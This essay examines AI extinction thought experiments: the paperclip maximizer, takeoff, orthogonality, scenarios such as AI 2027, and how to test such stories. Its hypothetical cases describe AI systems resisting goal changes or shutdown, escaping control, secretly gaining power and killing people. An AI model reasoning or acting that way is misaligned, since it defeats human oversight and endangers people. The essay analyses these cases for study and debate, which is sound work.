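# Thought experiments on the extinction of humanity by machine intelligence: how such scenarios are built and what they can establish

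## What an AI extinction thought experiment is

In an AI extinction thought experiment, someone reasons through an imagined case in which advanced machines cause the death of every human, in order to test or support a claim. In the best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Philosophers have used such cases to argue about what goals a machine might have, novelists have built plots on them, and policy researchers now write long versions for governments, with dates for the events. In everyday speech, people call all of these thought experiments, along with predictions and mathematical models of growth, but they are different things and go wrong in different ways.

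### One idea in four forms

In a thought experiment, one usually imagines a situation, lets it run, sees what happens and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) illustrates these steps with a case from the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. Either the spear flies on, and there was no edge, or something stops it, and that thing must itself take up space beyond the supposed edge. Lucretius concluded that space must be infinite. This seemingly airtight argument fails because he had assumed, without noticing, that whatever has no edge must go on for ever. A circle has a finite length and no edge, and the universe might be a three-dimensional analogue of the circle.

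In a thought experiment, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966, often cited as 1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine can design a better one, the better one can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind. The argument doesn't depend on a particular company, country or date, but it does depend on an unstated assumption that each improvement leaves enough room for the next.

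A scenario is a connected account of how events might lead from a stated starting point to an outcome. As a scenario, the same idea might go like this. In spring a company lets its best model rewrite the software that trains the next one. By autumn the changes arrive faster than the engineers can read them, and because a rival is close behind, the managers stop requiring a person to sign off on them. A year later nobody at the company could build the current model or explain how it works. Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the military, made such stories a planning tool in the 1950s. As Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, they laid out alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The Hudson Institute's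 *The Use of Scenarios* answers the complaint that scenarios lose touch with reality by pointing out that nobody should use them to make predictions. It also concedes that a scenario dramatises the possibility it describes and may do nothing to dramatise others, which is an important limit for extinction stories.

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, in a form that people can later check. Good also made a forecast when he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against him as a forecaster but doesn't weaken his argument about machines that design machines, because that argument included no date.

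A formal model replaces the story with quantities and a rule. Let *I* stand for the ability of the best machine, starting at 1 and growing at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*. Here *k* sets the pace, and *p* sets how strongly present ability feeds further progress. With *k* at 0.5 per year, ability after two years reaches 2.25 if *p* is 0.5 and about 2.72 if *p* is 1. If *p* is 2, ability becomes infinite at two years, which means the model no longer describes anything. After six months, however, the three values are roughly 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33, and an observer with noisy measurements could hardly tell them apart. The model states the assumption about room for improvement explicitly as the number *p*, but it does not include people, so it cannot show what they would do in those two years.

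Climate researchers faced the same confusion over terms, so the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, classified descriptions of the future by how plausible they must be and whether they have a stated likelihood. Under this scheme, a simple thought experiment may be very implausible as long as it is logically coherent. A scenario must be plausible and consistent but has no probability attached. The panel reserved "projection" for a model's estimate of one element of a larger system, and "probabilistic" for futures with a stated likelihood. A thought experiment, unlike a forecast, therefore can't be faulted for describing something that will probably never happen.

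### Superintelligence, takeoff and misalignment

Nearly every extinction story uses the term "superintelligence", which means a machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term much of its present meaning. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those tasks. His definition therefore excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. He also excluded corporations and the scientific community because they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects. Journalists often use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a synonym, but most researchers use it to mean something closer to human-level ability across all kinds of intellectual tasks.

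Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers describe it by how fast it happens and how many systems go through it. Bostrom thought it might take days rather than years. A scenario in which it takes decades, with hundreds of competing systems, gives people far more time to react.

A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its makers intended, which can happen without malice. For example, a system rewarded for reducing the number of customer complaints may learn to make complaining difficult. Some AI disaster scenarios do not involve misalignment. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists agents with bad goals as one of four types. The other three are AI that empowers malicious people, accidents with dangerous technology that AI helped to create, and competition that AI intensifies until everyone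 loses.

### What counts as extinction

Extinction means the death of every human being. The collapse of civilisation is different, even if it kills billions, because the survivors may rebuild. An existential catastrophe is a broader category that includes extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. Bostrom's earlier definition, from 2002, was an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises this threshold as needlessly high, because it excludes planet-wide disasters that humanity survives, however much suffering they cause. The objection is fair as a point about priorities, but the high threshold is still useful to somebody building an extinction story, because they have to establish whether anyone is left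 alive.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that shape their future. It can happen without extinction, since machines might keep people alive as pets or ignore them. Extinction can also happen without loss of control, as when a sect uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone. The most common mistake in these stories is to describe a machine seizing power and then write "and everyone dies", as though seizing power included killing everyone. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that people who talk about the probability of "doom" variously mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, so two people who both say "20%" may be talking about different outcomes.

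If machines killed every human being and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own, humanity would be extinct, but it is harder to say whether an existential catastrophe would have happened. Bostrom's wording does not settle this, because a thinking machine built on Earth is arguably Earth-originating intelligent life. On that reading, even the paperclip machine would not "annihilate" such life, so the answer depends on the word "potential", and therefore on what a universe of paperclips is worth. It is clearer to establish first whether any humans are left, and then argue about the value of whatever replaced them.

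### From Butler to Bostrom

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, began the modern line of these thought experiments. The young Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than plants and animals, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He did not think the successors would kill anyone. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better fed than before, because machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them. Butler ends by demanding, in a serious tone, the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun.

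Butler's comfort thus rested on machines' dependence on people, which the Czech writer Karel Čapek explored in *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". In the play, artificial workers rise up and kill every human but one, then discover that the formula for making robots has been burned and that they cannot reproduce without it. Dependence gives a machine a reason to keep people alive, but it protects them only if the machine understands that it needs them and acts accordingly. In the last act, two robots fall in love and the surviving human sends them out as a new Adam and Eve, so the question about successors is at least a century old.

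Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computing, brought the idea into science. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that machines would learn from experience. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's views on machines, reproduces a passage from the talk that is half a joke. Turing suggested that intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. But machines would not die, could sharpen their wits on one another and would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler reused his letter. Turing did not describe how machines would take control or what would then happen to people.

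Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that machines put in control could do harm without rebelling, because people may state their purpose badly and find out too late to intervene. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from the fact that a learning program could beat the person who had written it at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. A machine could therefore surprise its maker, and act faster than its maker could follow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for scoring the game differ from what the country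 really wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

Good's essay then provided the mechanism for growth. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Popular quotations tend to omit this condition. He still thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

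Bostrom combined these ideas in 2003. His short list of ways in which artificial minds may differ from human ones includes the paperclip machine as an example of a "completely arbitrary" goal. A few pages later, he describes it as the result of a design mistake by well-meaning programmers. Like Good, Bostrom favoured going ahead, although people now use the same premises to call for a halt. He argued that superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as weapons built with nanotechnology, so the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it with great care and as soon as possible.

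### Six examples

In the paperclip maximizer, the simplest of the modern cases, a superintelligence with a single pointless goal converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into the means of pursuing it. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes many systems instead of one. People train them towards whatever can be measured and slowly lose control of everything else, while systems that have learned to seek influence accumulate it.

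Critics long complained that nobody would describe in detail how AI could cause human extinction. In July 2024, AI Impacts still listed the lack of concrete, realistic scenarios among the general arguments against worrying about AI. The other four examples appeared between January and September 2025.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that machines don't need to seize power. They argued that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, those institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them, the reverse of the dependence Butler described. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American AI company almost month by month. In one of its two endings, misaligned AI kills everyone, first with biological weapons and then with drones that hunt down the few survivors. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*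 examines whether AI could use nuclear war, engineered pathogens or malicious interference with the climate to kill every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control, works in secret to gain power and eventually destroys humanity.

### The argument of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the subject reached readers who didn't know these works. Axios reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade, and that people at the AI company Anthropic were warning about it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how extinction would happen. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote in a post that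 Gulf News quoted in *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. The article also includes a reply from Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival. He called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment.

The stories also change when people retell them. Gulf News presented the paperclip machine as an example of a "false utopia", a world that people would have judged desirable but that turns out to lack something essential. Bostrom had described the false utopia as a separate and subtler failure, and a planet of paperclips does not fit the definition because people would not judge it desirable.

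Guerrero-Saade's charge has little force against the paperclip machine, since Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal on purpose to make a point about motives. It applies more strongly to *AI 2027*, which puts dates on events and presents the result as a plausible future, so readers are entitled to ask for evidence.

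## Deciding what the story is meant to prove

How much evidence an extinction story needs depends on what its author wants to prove. Some authors want only to illustrate an idea or help people discover one, which Levy (2024), in *Thought Experiments Repositioned*, counts among the uncontroversial uses of thought experiments. The controversy is about using them to justify a claim. An author who wants to do that can use an extinction story to refute a general principle, show that an outcome is possible, trace how it would come about, or show that it is likely. Each of these aims requires more evidence than the one before.

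### Four jobs and their tests

A single exception refutes a principle about all cases, even if the exception is extremely rare. The standard example in philosophy is Edmund Gettier's attack on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments* (Grundmann 2015) retells a version in which Smith has always seen Jones drive a Ford and infers that someone in the office owns one. Jones has sold his car and now drives a rented one, but another colleague does own a Ford. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet most people won't call it knowledge. The paperclip maximizer serves as the same kind of counterexample to the principle that any sufficiently intelligent machine would have sensible goals. Such a counterexample works only if the imagined case really falls under the principle and somebody holds the principle in its strict form. It doesn't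 refute the view that intelligent machines will *usually* have sensible goals.

A possibility claim, such as "AI could kill everyone", also needs only one good case, but it is about the real world. The author has to say what kind of possibility they mean and give enough detail for a reader to check that no step is impossible. "The machine invents a weapon" fails this test because the reader can't tell whether anyone could build such a weapon.

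Tracing a mechanism means showing how each event causes the next. One can test this by removing an event. If the managers in a story dismiss their safety team, and everything would have gone the same way with the team still there, the dismissal is not part of the mechanism. The mechanism should also hold if the company, country and year are changed. In his essay on failure, Christiano mostly tries to trace a mechanism, so he doesn't need named characters.

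No story can show by itself that an outcome is likely, because likelihood depends on all the other ways things might go, and the author has left those out. Showing that it is likely requires comparing it with those alternatives, using evidence from outside the story. Writers often show that something is possible and then carry on as though they had shown it to be likely.

Even experts can misjudge what a thought experiment is for. Bokulich and Frappier retell a case from physics in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*. Albert Einstein imagined a box with a clock-driven shutter that releases one particle of light at a known moment. Weighing the box before and after gives the particle's energy. Quantum mechanics limits how exactly anyone can know both the time and the energy, so Niels Bohr took the box as an attack on that limit. He answered that the box shifts in the Earth's gravity during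 the weighing, which by Einstein's own theory of relativity changes the rate of the clock. But in July 1931 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest wrote to Bohr that Einstein had long since stopped doubting the limit and had invented the box "for a totally different purpose". According to one historian, Einstein wanted to show that quantum mechanics was incomplete, so Bohr's ingenious reply may have missed the point. An author can prevent such a misreading by stating the claim in a sentence before the story begins.

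### Why an imagined case can teach anything

People sometimes learn from thought experiments, which is puzzling because, unlike laboratory experiments, they involve no observation. Philosophers usually argue about how this works using Galileo's falling bodies as the example.

Aristotle held that heavy things fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined tying a musket ball to a cannonball and dropping them together. If Aristotle was right, the slower musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster. Since it can't do both, Galileo concluded that all bodies fall at the same speed. James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* (2004), calls this arguably the most beautiful thought experiment ever devised. He adds that a real drop from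 a tower would have been less useful to Galileo, because in air a cannonball does land before a musket ball.

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), replies that thought experiments are arguments in disguise. They describe a hypothetical situation and contain particulars that the conclusion doesn't need, such as the size of the tower. Whatever they teach about the world was already in the premises, as things people knew or took for granted. Set out in this way, Galileo's case has three premises:

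1. Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
2. A slow body tied to a fast one slows it down.
3. Two bodies tied together count as one body, with their combined weight.

The premises can't all be true, but a stubborn Aristotelian could keep the first and give up one of the others. Grundmann asks why the pair shouldn't fall faster than either ball. He also points out that the second premise is plausible only if the rope is flexible, and then it is less clear that the two balls count as one body. Galileo's positive conclusion needs further support, because the contradiction doesn't rule out that, say, colour affects how fast things fall. So even this model example of a successful thought experiment is better at refuting a theory than at establishing one.

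The main objection to Norton is that stories and arguments don't match one to one. Michael Bishop pointed out that Einstein and Bohr discussed the same box and reached opposite conclusions, which they couldn't have done if the thought experiment were a single argument. Norton answers that they had two similar thought experiments, because only Bohr's version included relativity. That seems right, but as Bokulich and Frappier point out, authors often specify so little that readers can reconstruct several arguments from one story. Two people who argue about an extinction scenario may have different premises in mind without knowing it.

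Brown denies that argument is the whole explanation. Galileo made no new observations, and his result is not a truth of logic. If red things fell faster than blue ones, Galileo's method would fail, because tying two red balls together doesn't make anything redder. Brown concludes that in a few special cases people perceive a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive numbers, a view called Platonism. Norton objects that nobody could tell when such a perception had gone wrong. People know that sight gets worse in the dark or with one eye covered, but they don't know what would impair their perception of laws. Platonism would in any case be little help with AI stories, because Brown claims direct insight only into laws of nature, and the stories depend on how companies, governments and particular machines behave.

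The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had a more down-to-earth explanation. He thought that people draw on "instinctive knowledge" stored up from experience. His favourite case came from the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin, who imagined a chain draped over a wedge with two frictionless slopes. It isn't obvious whether the chain will slide. But if its ends were joined by more links hanging underneath, a chain that slid would never stop, and everybody knows that this doesn't happen, so the chain stays put. Grundmann gives the everyday example of a hiker who imagines jumping a stream to judge whether the jump is possible.

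The hiker's judgement is worth something because the hiker has jumped before. Mach's account is difficult to apply to superintelligence because people have no such experience with it. They have a lifetime's practice with other people, so they easily imagine it with human ambition or human mercy. Imagining the scenario vividly doesn't help either. Norton imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which powers the motor, while a shiny brass meter shows electricity to spare. The machine is easy to picture, but it would violate conservation of energy.

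Tamar Gendler (1998) argues in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* that reasoning about particular imagined things can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. The Aristotelian has logical ways out, but someone who pictures two balls on a rope stops believing in them. Norton replies that plain arguments change people's concepts too, and asks why anyone should trust a reaction to an imaginary case. His question is harder to answer for AI than for falling balls. An author can accept much of what Gendler says and still use Norton's method, by using the concrete case to notice a premise that people would have passed over, then writing the premise down and checking it.

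### Taking a story apart

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a story told to draw out a particular reaction. According to the New Statesman (2024), he was responding to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a manual. Searle used it to argue that a computer could process language without understanding any. Dennett objected that readers picture somebody flicking through a book, when imitating human language would take billions of lines of code, which nobody can really imagine. He wasn't against intuition pumps in general, and in *Intuition Pumps* he describes the great ones in philosophy as "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes his advice, which he credits to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, to treat the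 story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs". If a change that shouldn't matter alters the reader's reaction, something other than the stated argument is producing that reaction.

The following short story was made up for this purpose.

> A government puts an AI system in charge of the national electricity grid and tells it to minimise blackouts. The system finds that people cause most of them, by overloading lines, digging through cables and botching repairs. One winter night it releases a nerve agent that it secretly commissioned, which kills everyone on Earth by morning and ends the blackouts.

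Suppose that the author wants to refute the principle that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal is always harmless. The premises, written out, are these:

1. The system wants to minimise blackouts and wants nothing else.
2. Killing everyone would reduce blackouts more than anything else the system could do.
3. The system knows this.
4. The system is able to kill everyone, and nobody stops it.
5. A system does whatever it knows will best achieve its goal, if it can.

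It follows that the system kills everyone. The fifth premise appears nowhere in the story, and the second is much stronger than anything in it. People cause most blackouts, but that doesn't mean killing them is the best remedy.

The next step is to mark which details the conclusion needs. Winter, night and the government appear in none of the premises, and changing them one at a time doesn't affect the conclusion. Norton remarks that Einstein's imaginary lift can be wood, steel or brass. The story would work almost as well if the grid were replaced by a water company that wants to minimise leaks.

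Other changes would break the story. If the government tells the system to deliver as much electricity as possible to people's homes, killing the customers lowers its score. The story worked only because the system was told to minimize failures. The ending also depends on what counts as a blackout, which the author probably never considered. If any dead power line counts, the system needs someone to repair the lines after a storm. Unless it has machines for this, it has a reason to keep people alive, the same one that comforted Samuel Butler. If a blackout means that a customer has no power, there can be no blackouts once everyone is dead, even if the grid is in ruins.

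Which details matter depends on what the story is meant to do. An author who wants to refute the principle can leave the nerve agent vague, because any means of killing everyone would do. But if the story is meant to trace a mechanism, the nerve agent is the central link, and the story omits who makes it, how much of it there is, and how it reaches a research station in Antarctica.

The next step is to write the opposing story. Norton collects pairs of thought experiments that support opposite conclusions, and he insists that one must find the fault in at least one of each pair. One pair concerns a helicopter. The lift *L* of a rotor is the mass of air *m* that it pushes down each second multiplied by the speed *v* of that air, so *L* = *mv*. A rotor of twice the radius sweeps four times the area. If it turns at half the rate, it moves 2*m* of air at a speed of *v*/2, and the lift is still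 *mv*. Repeating this forever leads to an infinitely large rotor that doesn't turn but still produces lift. In the opposing story, a rotor that isn't turning produces no lift at any finite size, so an infinite one produces none either. Norton finds the fault in the first story, because lift needs moving air and there is none in the limit, so the limit no longer describes a physical system. An author who extends a trend until the machine has unlimited ability should look for the same fault.

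The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a lower standard for an opposing story, comparing it to a defence lawyer's alternative account of the evidence, which only has to be plausible enough to raise a doubt. Its example is Dennett's reply to the philosopher Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new, so there seems to be more to the world than physical facts. Dennett gives her a bright blue banana instead, and she isn't fooled, because somebody who knew every physical fact would notice the wrong colour at once.

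An opposing story for the grid must begin in the same place:

> The system finds that people cause most blackouts. It also finds that engineers would probably discover a plot to kill people and switch the system off, and that the grid would then be run less well. Burying the cables and limiting the load on the busiest lines would prevent nearly as many blackouts as killing people would, at almost no risk. The system therefore kills nobody and sends the ministry an estimate for the cables.

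The second story does not rescue the principle that harmless-sounding goals are always harmless, because one exception is enough to refute it. Nor does it refute the claim that such a system could kill everyone, since an outcome that could happen could also fail to happen. Critics who answer a possibility claim with a happier ending have therefore not answered it. If the claim is that extinction is *likely*, however, the second story is at least as good as the first. The two differ over the second premise, and probably over how capable the system is, since the engineers would catch a weak system and a very strong one might have little to fear from them. Comparing the stories gives people a question they can investigate, which neither story does alone.

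### From conceivable to probable

Something is conceivable, in the everyday sense, if a person can imagine it without noticing anything wrong. It is logically possible if it contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A scenario about the real future must also be reachable from its starting point in the time available. It can meet all these conditions and still be improbable. People tend to move from one of these claims to the next without noticing that they differ.

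Aristotle's followers could easily conceive of heavy bodies falling faster than light ones, but Galileo argued that this picture contradicts itself. Being free of contradiction doesn't show that something is possible either. The *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, "there is a prime number that is also a prime minister", which breaks no rule of formal logic but couldn't be true. Norton's motor and generator would break the laws of nature. And physics allows all the air in a room to gather in one corner, but this is so unlikely that nobody needs to prepare for it.

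Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher, thinks people know much less about what is possible than they suppose. He accepts that they know a table could have stood two feet to the left, but he compares confident claims about remote possibilities to guesses about the distance of the stars by ancient people who were good at judging the distance of a tree. His best-known example is transparent iron. Somebody might imagine a Nobel Prize winner thanking those who supported the long search for transparent iron and holding up what looks like a sheet of glass. This is no evidence that such iron is possible, because the same scene could be a hoax. To imagine transparent iron itself, one would have to work at a solid-state physicist's level of detail. *Modal epistemology made concrete* quotes him making the same complaint about philosophers who call a naturally purple cow possible without asking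 whether any DNA could produce the pigment and still be a cow's.

He also compares logic to a map on which someone has marked certain islands "uninhabitable", without claiming to have marked them all. A mark is good evidence against settling on an island, but an unmarked island may be uninhabitable too, and the missing mark is no evidence that anybody could live there. Similarly, a contradiction rules a story out, but failing to find one doesn't show that the story is possible.

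In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Margot Strohminger and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri reply that van Inwagen relies on a doubtful theory, that people must imagine a complete possible world to know that something is possible. They prefer an account by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which we suppose that the thing happens, work out what would follow given everything else we know, and accept it as possible if a thorough search turns up no contradiction. Such a search can miss something, but if it could never give knowledge, nobody would know even that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. They also note that science textbooks are full of states of affairs that are remote from everyday life but that we know to be possible.

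They concede that the search gets harder as a story departs further from how things are, because the author can hold fewer known facts fixed. This is the part of van Inwagen's warning that is useful to anyone writing about AI. Most extinction stories keep the actual laws of nature, which makes them easier to support than stories about universes with different physics. Some parts of them stay even closer to how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the principle, accepted by most philosophers, that whatever is actual is possible, and species do die out. The weak parts are usually the invented ones. "It releases a nerve agent, and by morning everyone is dead" has the same flaw as van Inwagen's Nobel ceremony, since the scene also fits an agent that kills one city and disperses.

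The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes thinks thought experiments should obey the known laws of nature and use "science fact" instead of science fiction. This standard is too strict for a story that refutes a principle about all possible minds, because such a principle covers minds that nobody could build. But it is right for a claim about what could happen to people on this planet, and the grid story as it stands doesn't meet it.

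An author can fix this by adding detail about the chemistry, the factories and the delivery, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. A story detailed enough to show that extinction is physically possible is therefore a poor guide to how likely extinction is. Anyone arguing that it is likely has to make the case for a broad class of stories, most of them unwritten.

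## Giving the machine a goal

In one scenario, the system that runs the electricity grid kills everyone because its makers told it to minimise blackouts. A slightly different goal would have made it harmless, so anyone who writes about a misaligned machine has to decide what its goal is and how it got that goal. The paperclip maximizer is a good first case because its goal is simple enough to write down exactly and people still disagree about where the goal comes from.

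### The story in 2003 and 2014

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. His reason was that a machine with a top goal evaluates every option, including a change of goal, by the goal it has now. He intended this as reassurance that a machine whose top goal is friendliness won't deliberately become unfriendly, just as a true friend wouldn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you, but the same reasoning is alarming if the goal is paperclips. Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and he allowed that humans may not have one.

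By 2014, when his book *Superintelligence* came out, Nick Bostrom was telling the story differently. In his version in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), people give the machine "an explicit goal", such as maximising the number of paperclips. In the book, he also considers a more modest goal. As *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals* recounts, a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips might make them and then be unable to rule out that it had only imagined doing so. With no other goal, it goes on building equipment to check.

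Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a website about AI safety, defines the goal exactly. The machine takes the action with the highest expected value of *U* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …, where *t*ᵢ is the number of seconds paperclip *i* lasts over the lifetime of the universe. The trillionth paperclip therefore adds as much to the total as the first, if it lasts as long. This goal also leads the machine to take large risks. Given a choice between a million paperclips for certain and a 1% chance of a billion equally durable ones, it chooses the 1% chance, because 1% of a billion is ten million.

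Written as an argument, the story has five premises:

1. The machine has one final goal, which is that there should be as many paperclips as possible for as long as possible.
2. It keeps this goal however intelligent it becomes.
3. It always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips.
4. Using all the matter and energy within reach, including what people need to live, would lead to more paperclips than any plan that spares people.
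5. The machine knows this, and nobody can stop it.

It follows that the machine takes what people need to live. Whether everyone would then die is a further question. The first four premises are about goals, and the fifth is mostly about power.

### A careless order or an accidental goal

Most people who retell the story explain the first premise with a careless order. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* gives a typical version, in which John asks an AI named Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, opens factories, melts down the Eiffel Tower and finally kills everyone so that nobody can switch her off. This version replaces the first premise with two others, that somebody gave the order and that the machine adopts the order's literal words as its final goal.

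According to Multicore, Swimmer963 and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky says he intended a different lesson, that people might try to give a machine one goal while its internal processes settled on another that looks completely arbitrary to them. The new name refers to tiny molecular shapes that the machine happens to value. On this reading, nobody asks the machine for paperclips. The first premise now requires that training rewards behaviour without fixing the goal behind it, and that the resulting goal leads to very different behaviour once the machine has more options. Researchers call a badly chosen goal "outer misalignment" and a failure to instil the chosen goal "inner misalignment".

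Bostrom's 2003 text fits neither reading neatly. In it, well-meaning programmers make a mistake when they design the machine's goal system, which is possible only if programmers design goal systems at all.

The two readings lead to different remedies. If the danger is a careless order, people can try to word their orders better. If training has left the machine with a goal of its own, such as making paperclips, it may pursue that goal whatever John asks for and however carefully he words it.

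The careless-order reading has also become less plausible. The obvious objection to it is that a superintelligence would know what John meant. Bostrom's answer, according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, is that it would know but wouldn't care. If its goal is to make people smile, it may work directly on their facial muscles, even though it knows they wanted to be happy. *Varieties of doom* replies that AI systems will probably understand what people mean long before they are superintelligent, so developers could train them to do what people mean while they are still weak enough to correct. A reader's comment under the summary adds that a machine able to understand "make ten paperclips" should also be able to understand "without killing anyone". These are good objections to the careless order, but they don't rule out the accidental goal, because understanding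 an instruction doesn't guarantee that training has made the machine care about it. An author writing now should use the accidental goal, and should say so, since most readers will otherwise assume the careless order.

### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very clever machine could go on wanting something stupid. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, so he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. He excludes a few points, since a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

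Yudkowsky makes the same point more briefly in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines an alien who credibly promises to pay humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and their reasoning would be the same if somebody wanted the paperclips for their own sake.

A machine's ability to plan makes it dangerous, and it could plan well even if, as some philosophers will object, having such a goal makes it irrational. Bostrom answers the objection with the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. That may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

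The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think this answer relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out their case before replying to it. They argue that a machine needs *general* intelligence to escape human control, meaning that it outperforms people in virtually every domain. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Ethics is one of the domains in which people reason, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence would be better at ethics too, and would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to win at the board game Go. In the standard stories, it can work out that it might rob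 a bank to bribe its opponent, and that it can't win if somebody turns it off, but it never seems to realize that killing everyone is bad or that one should keep promises. Müller and Cannon call it arbitrary to suppose that the machine can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, replies that the machine can consider these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence, for example, makes one less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", the claim that killing everyone is bad in itself is false. If it means "contrary to the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that the claim is true and still not care. Reflecting on its goals would not help either. A paperclip machine that considers preserving ecosystems instead would compare the two goals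 by the number of paperclips each would produce, because that is the standard it has.

He allows one kind of exception. A stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. It might also offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the paperclip machine complies. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal, because doing so would leave more paperclips in existence.

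The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. This is a fair defence of a thought experiment, since an author may stipulate the machine's goal. But it does not show whether real machines have final goals that stable, and Häggström himself admits to "a bit of circularity" here.

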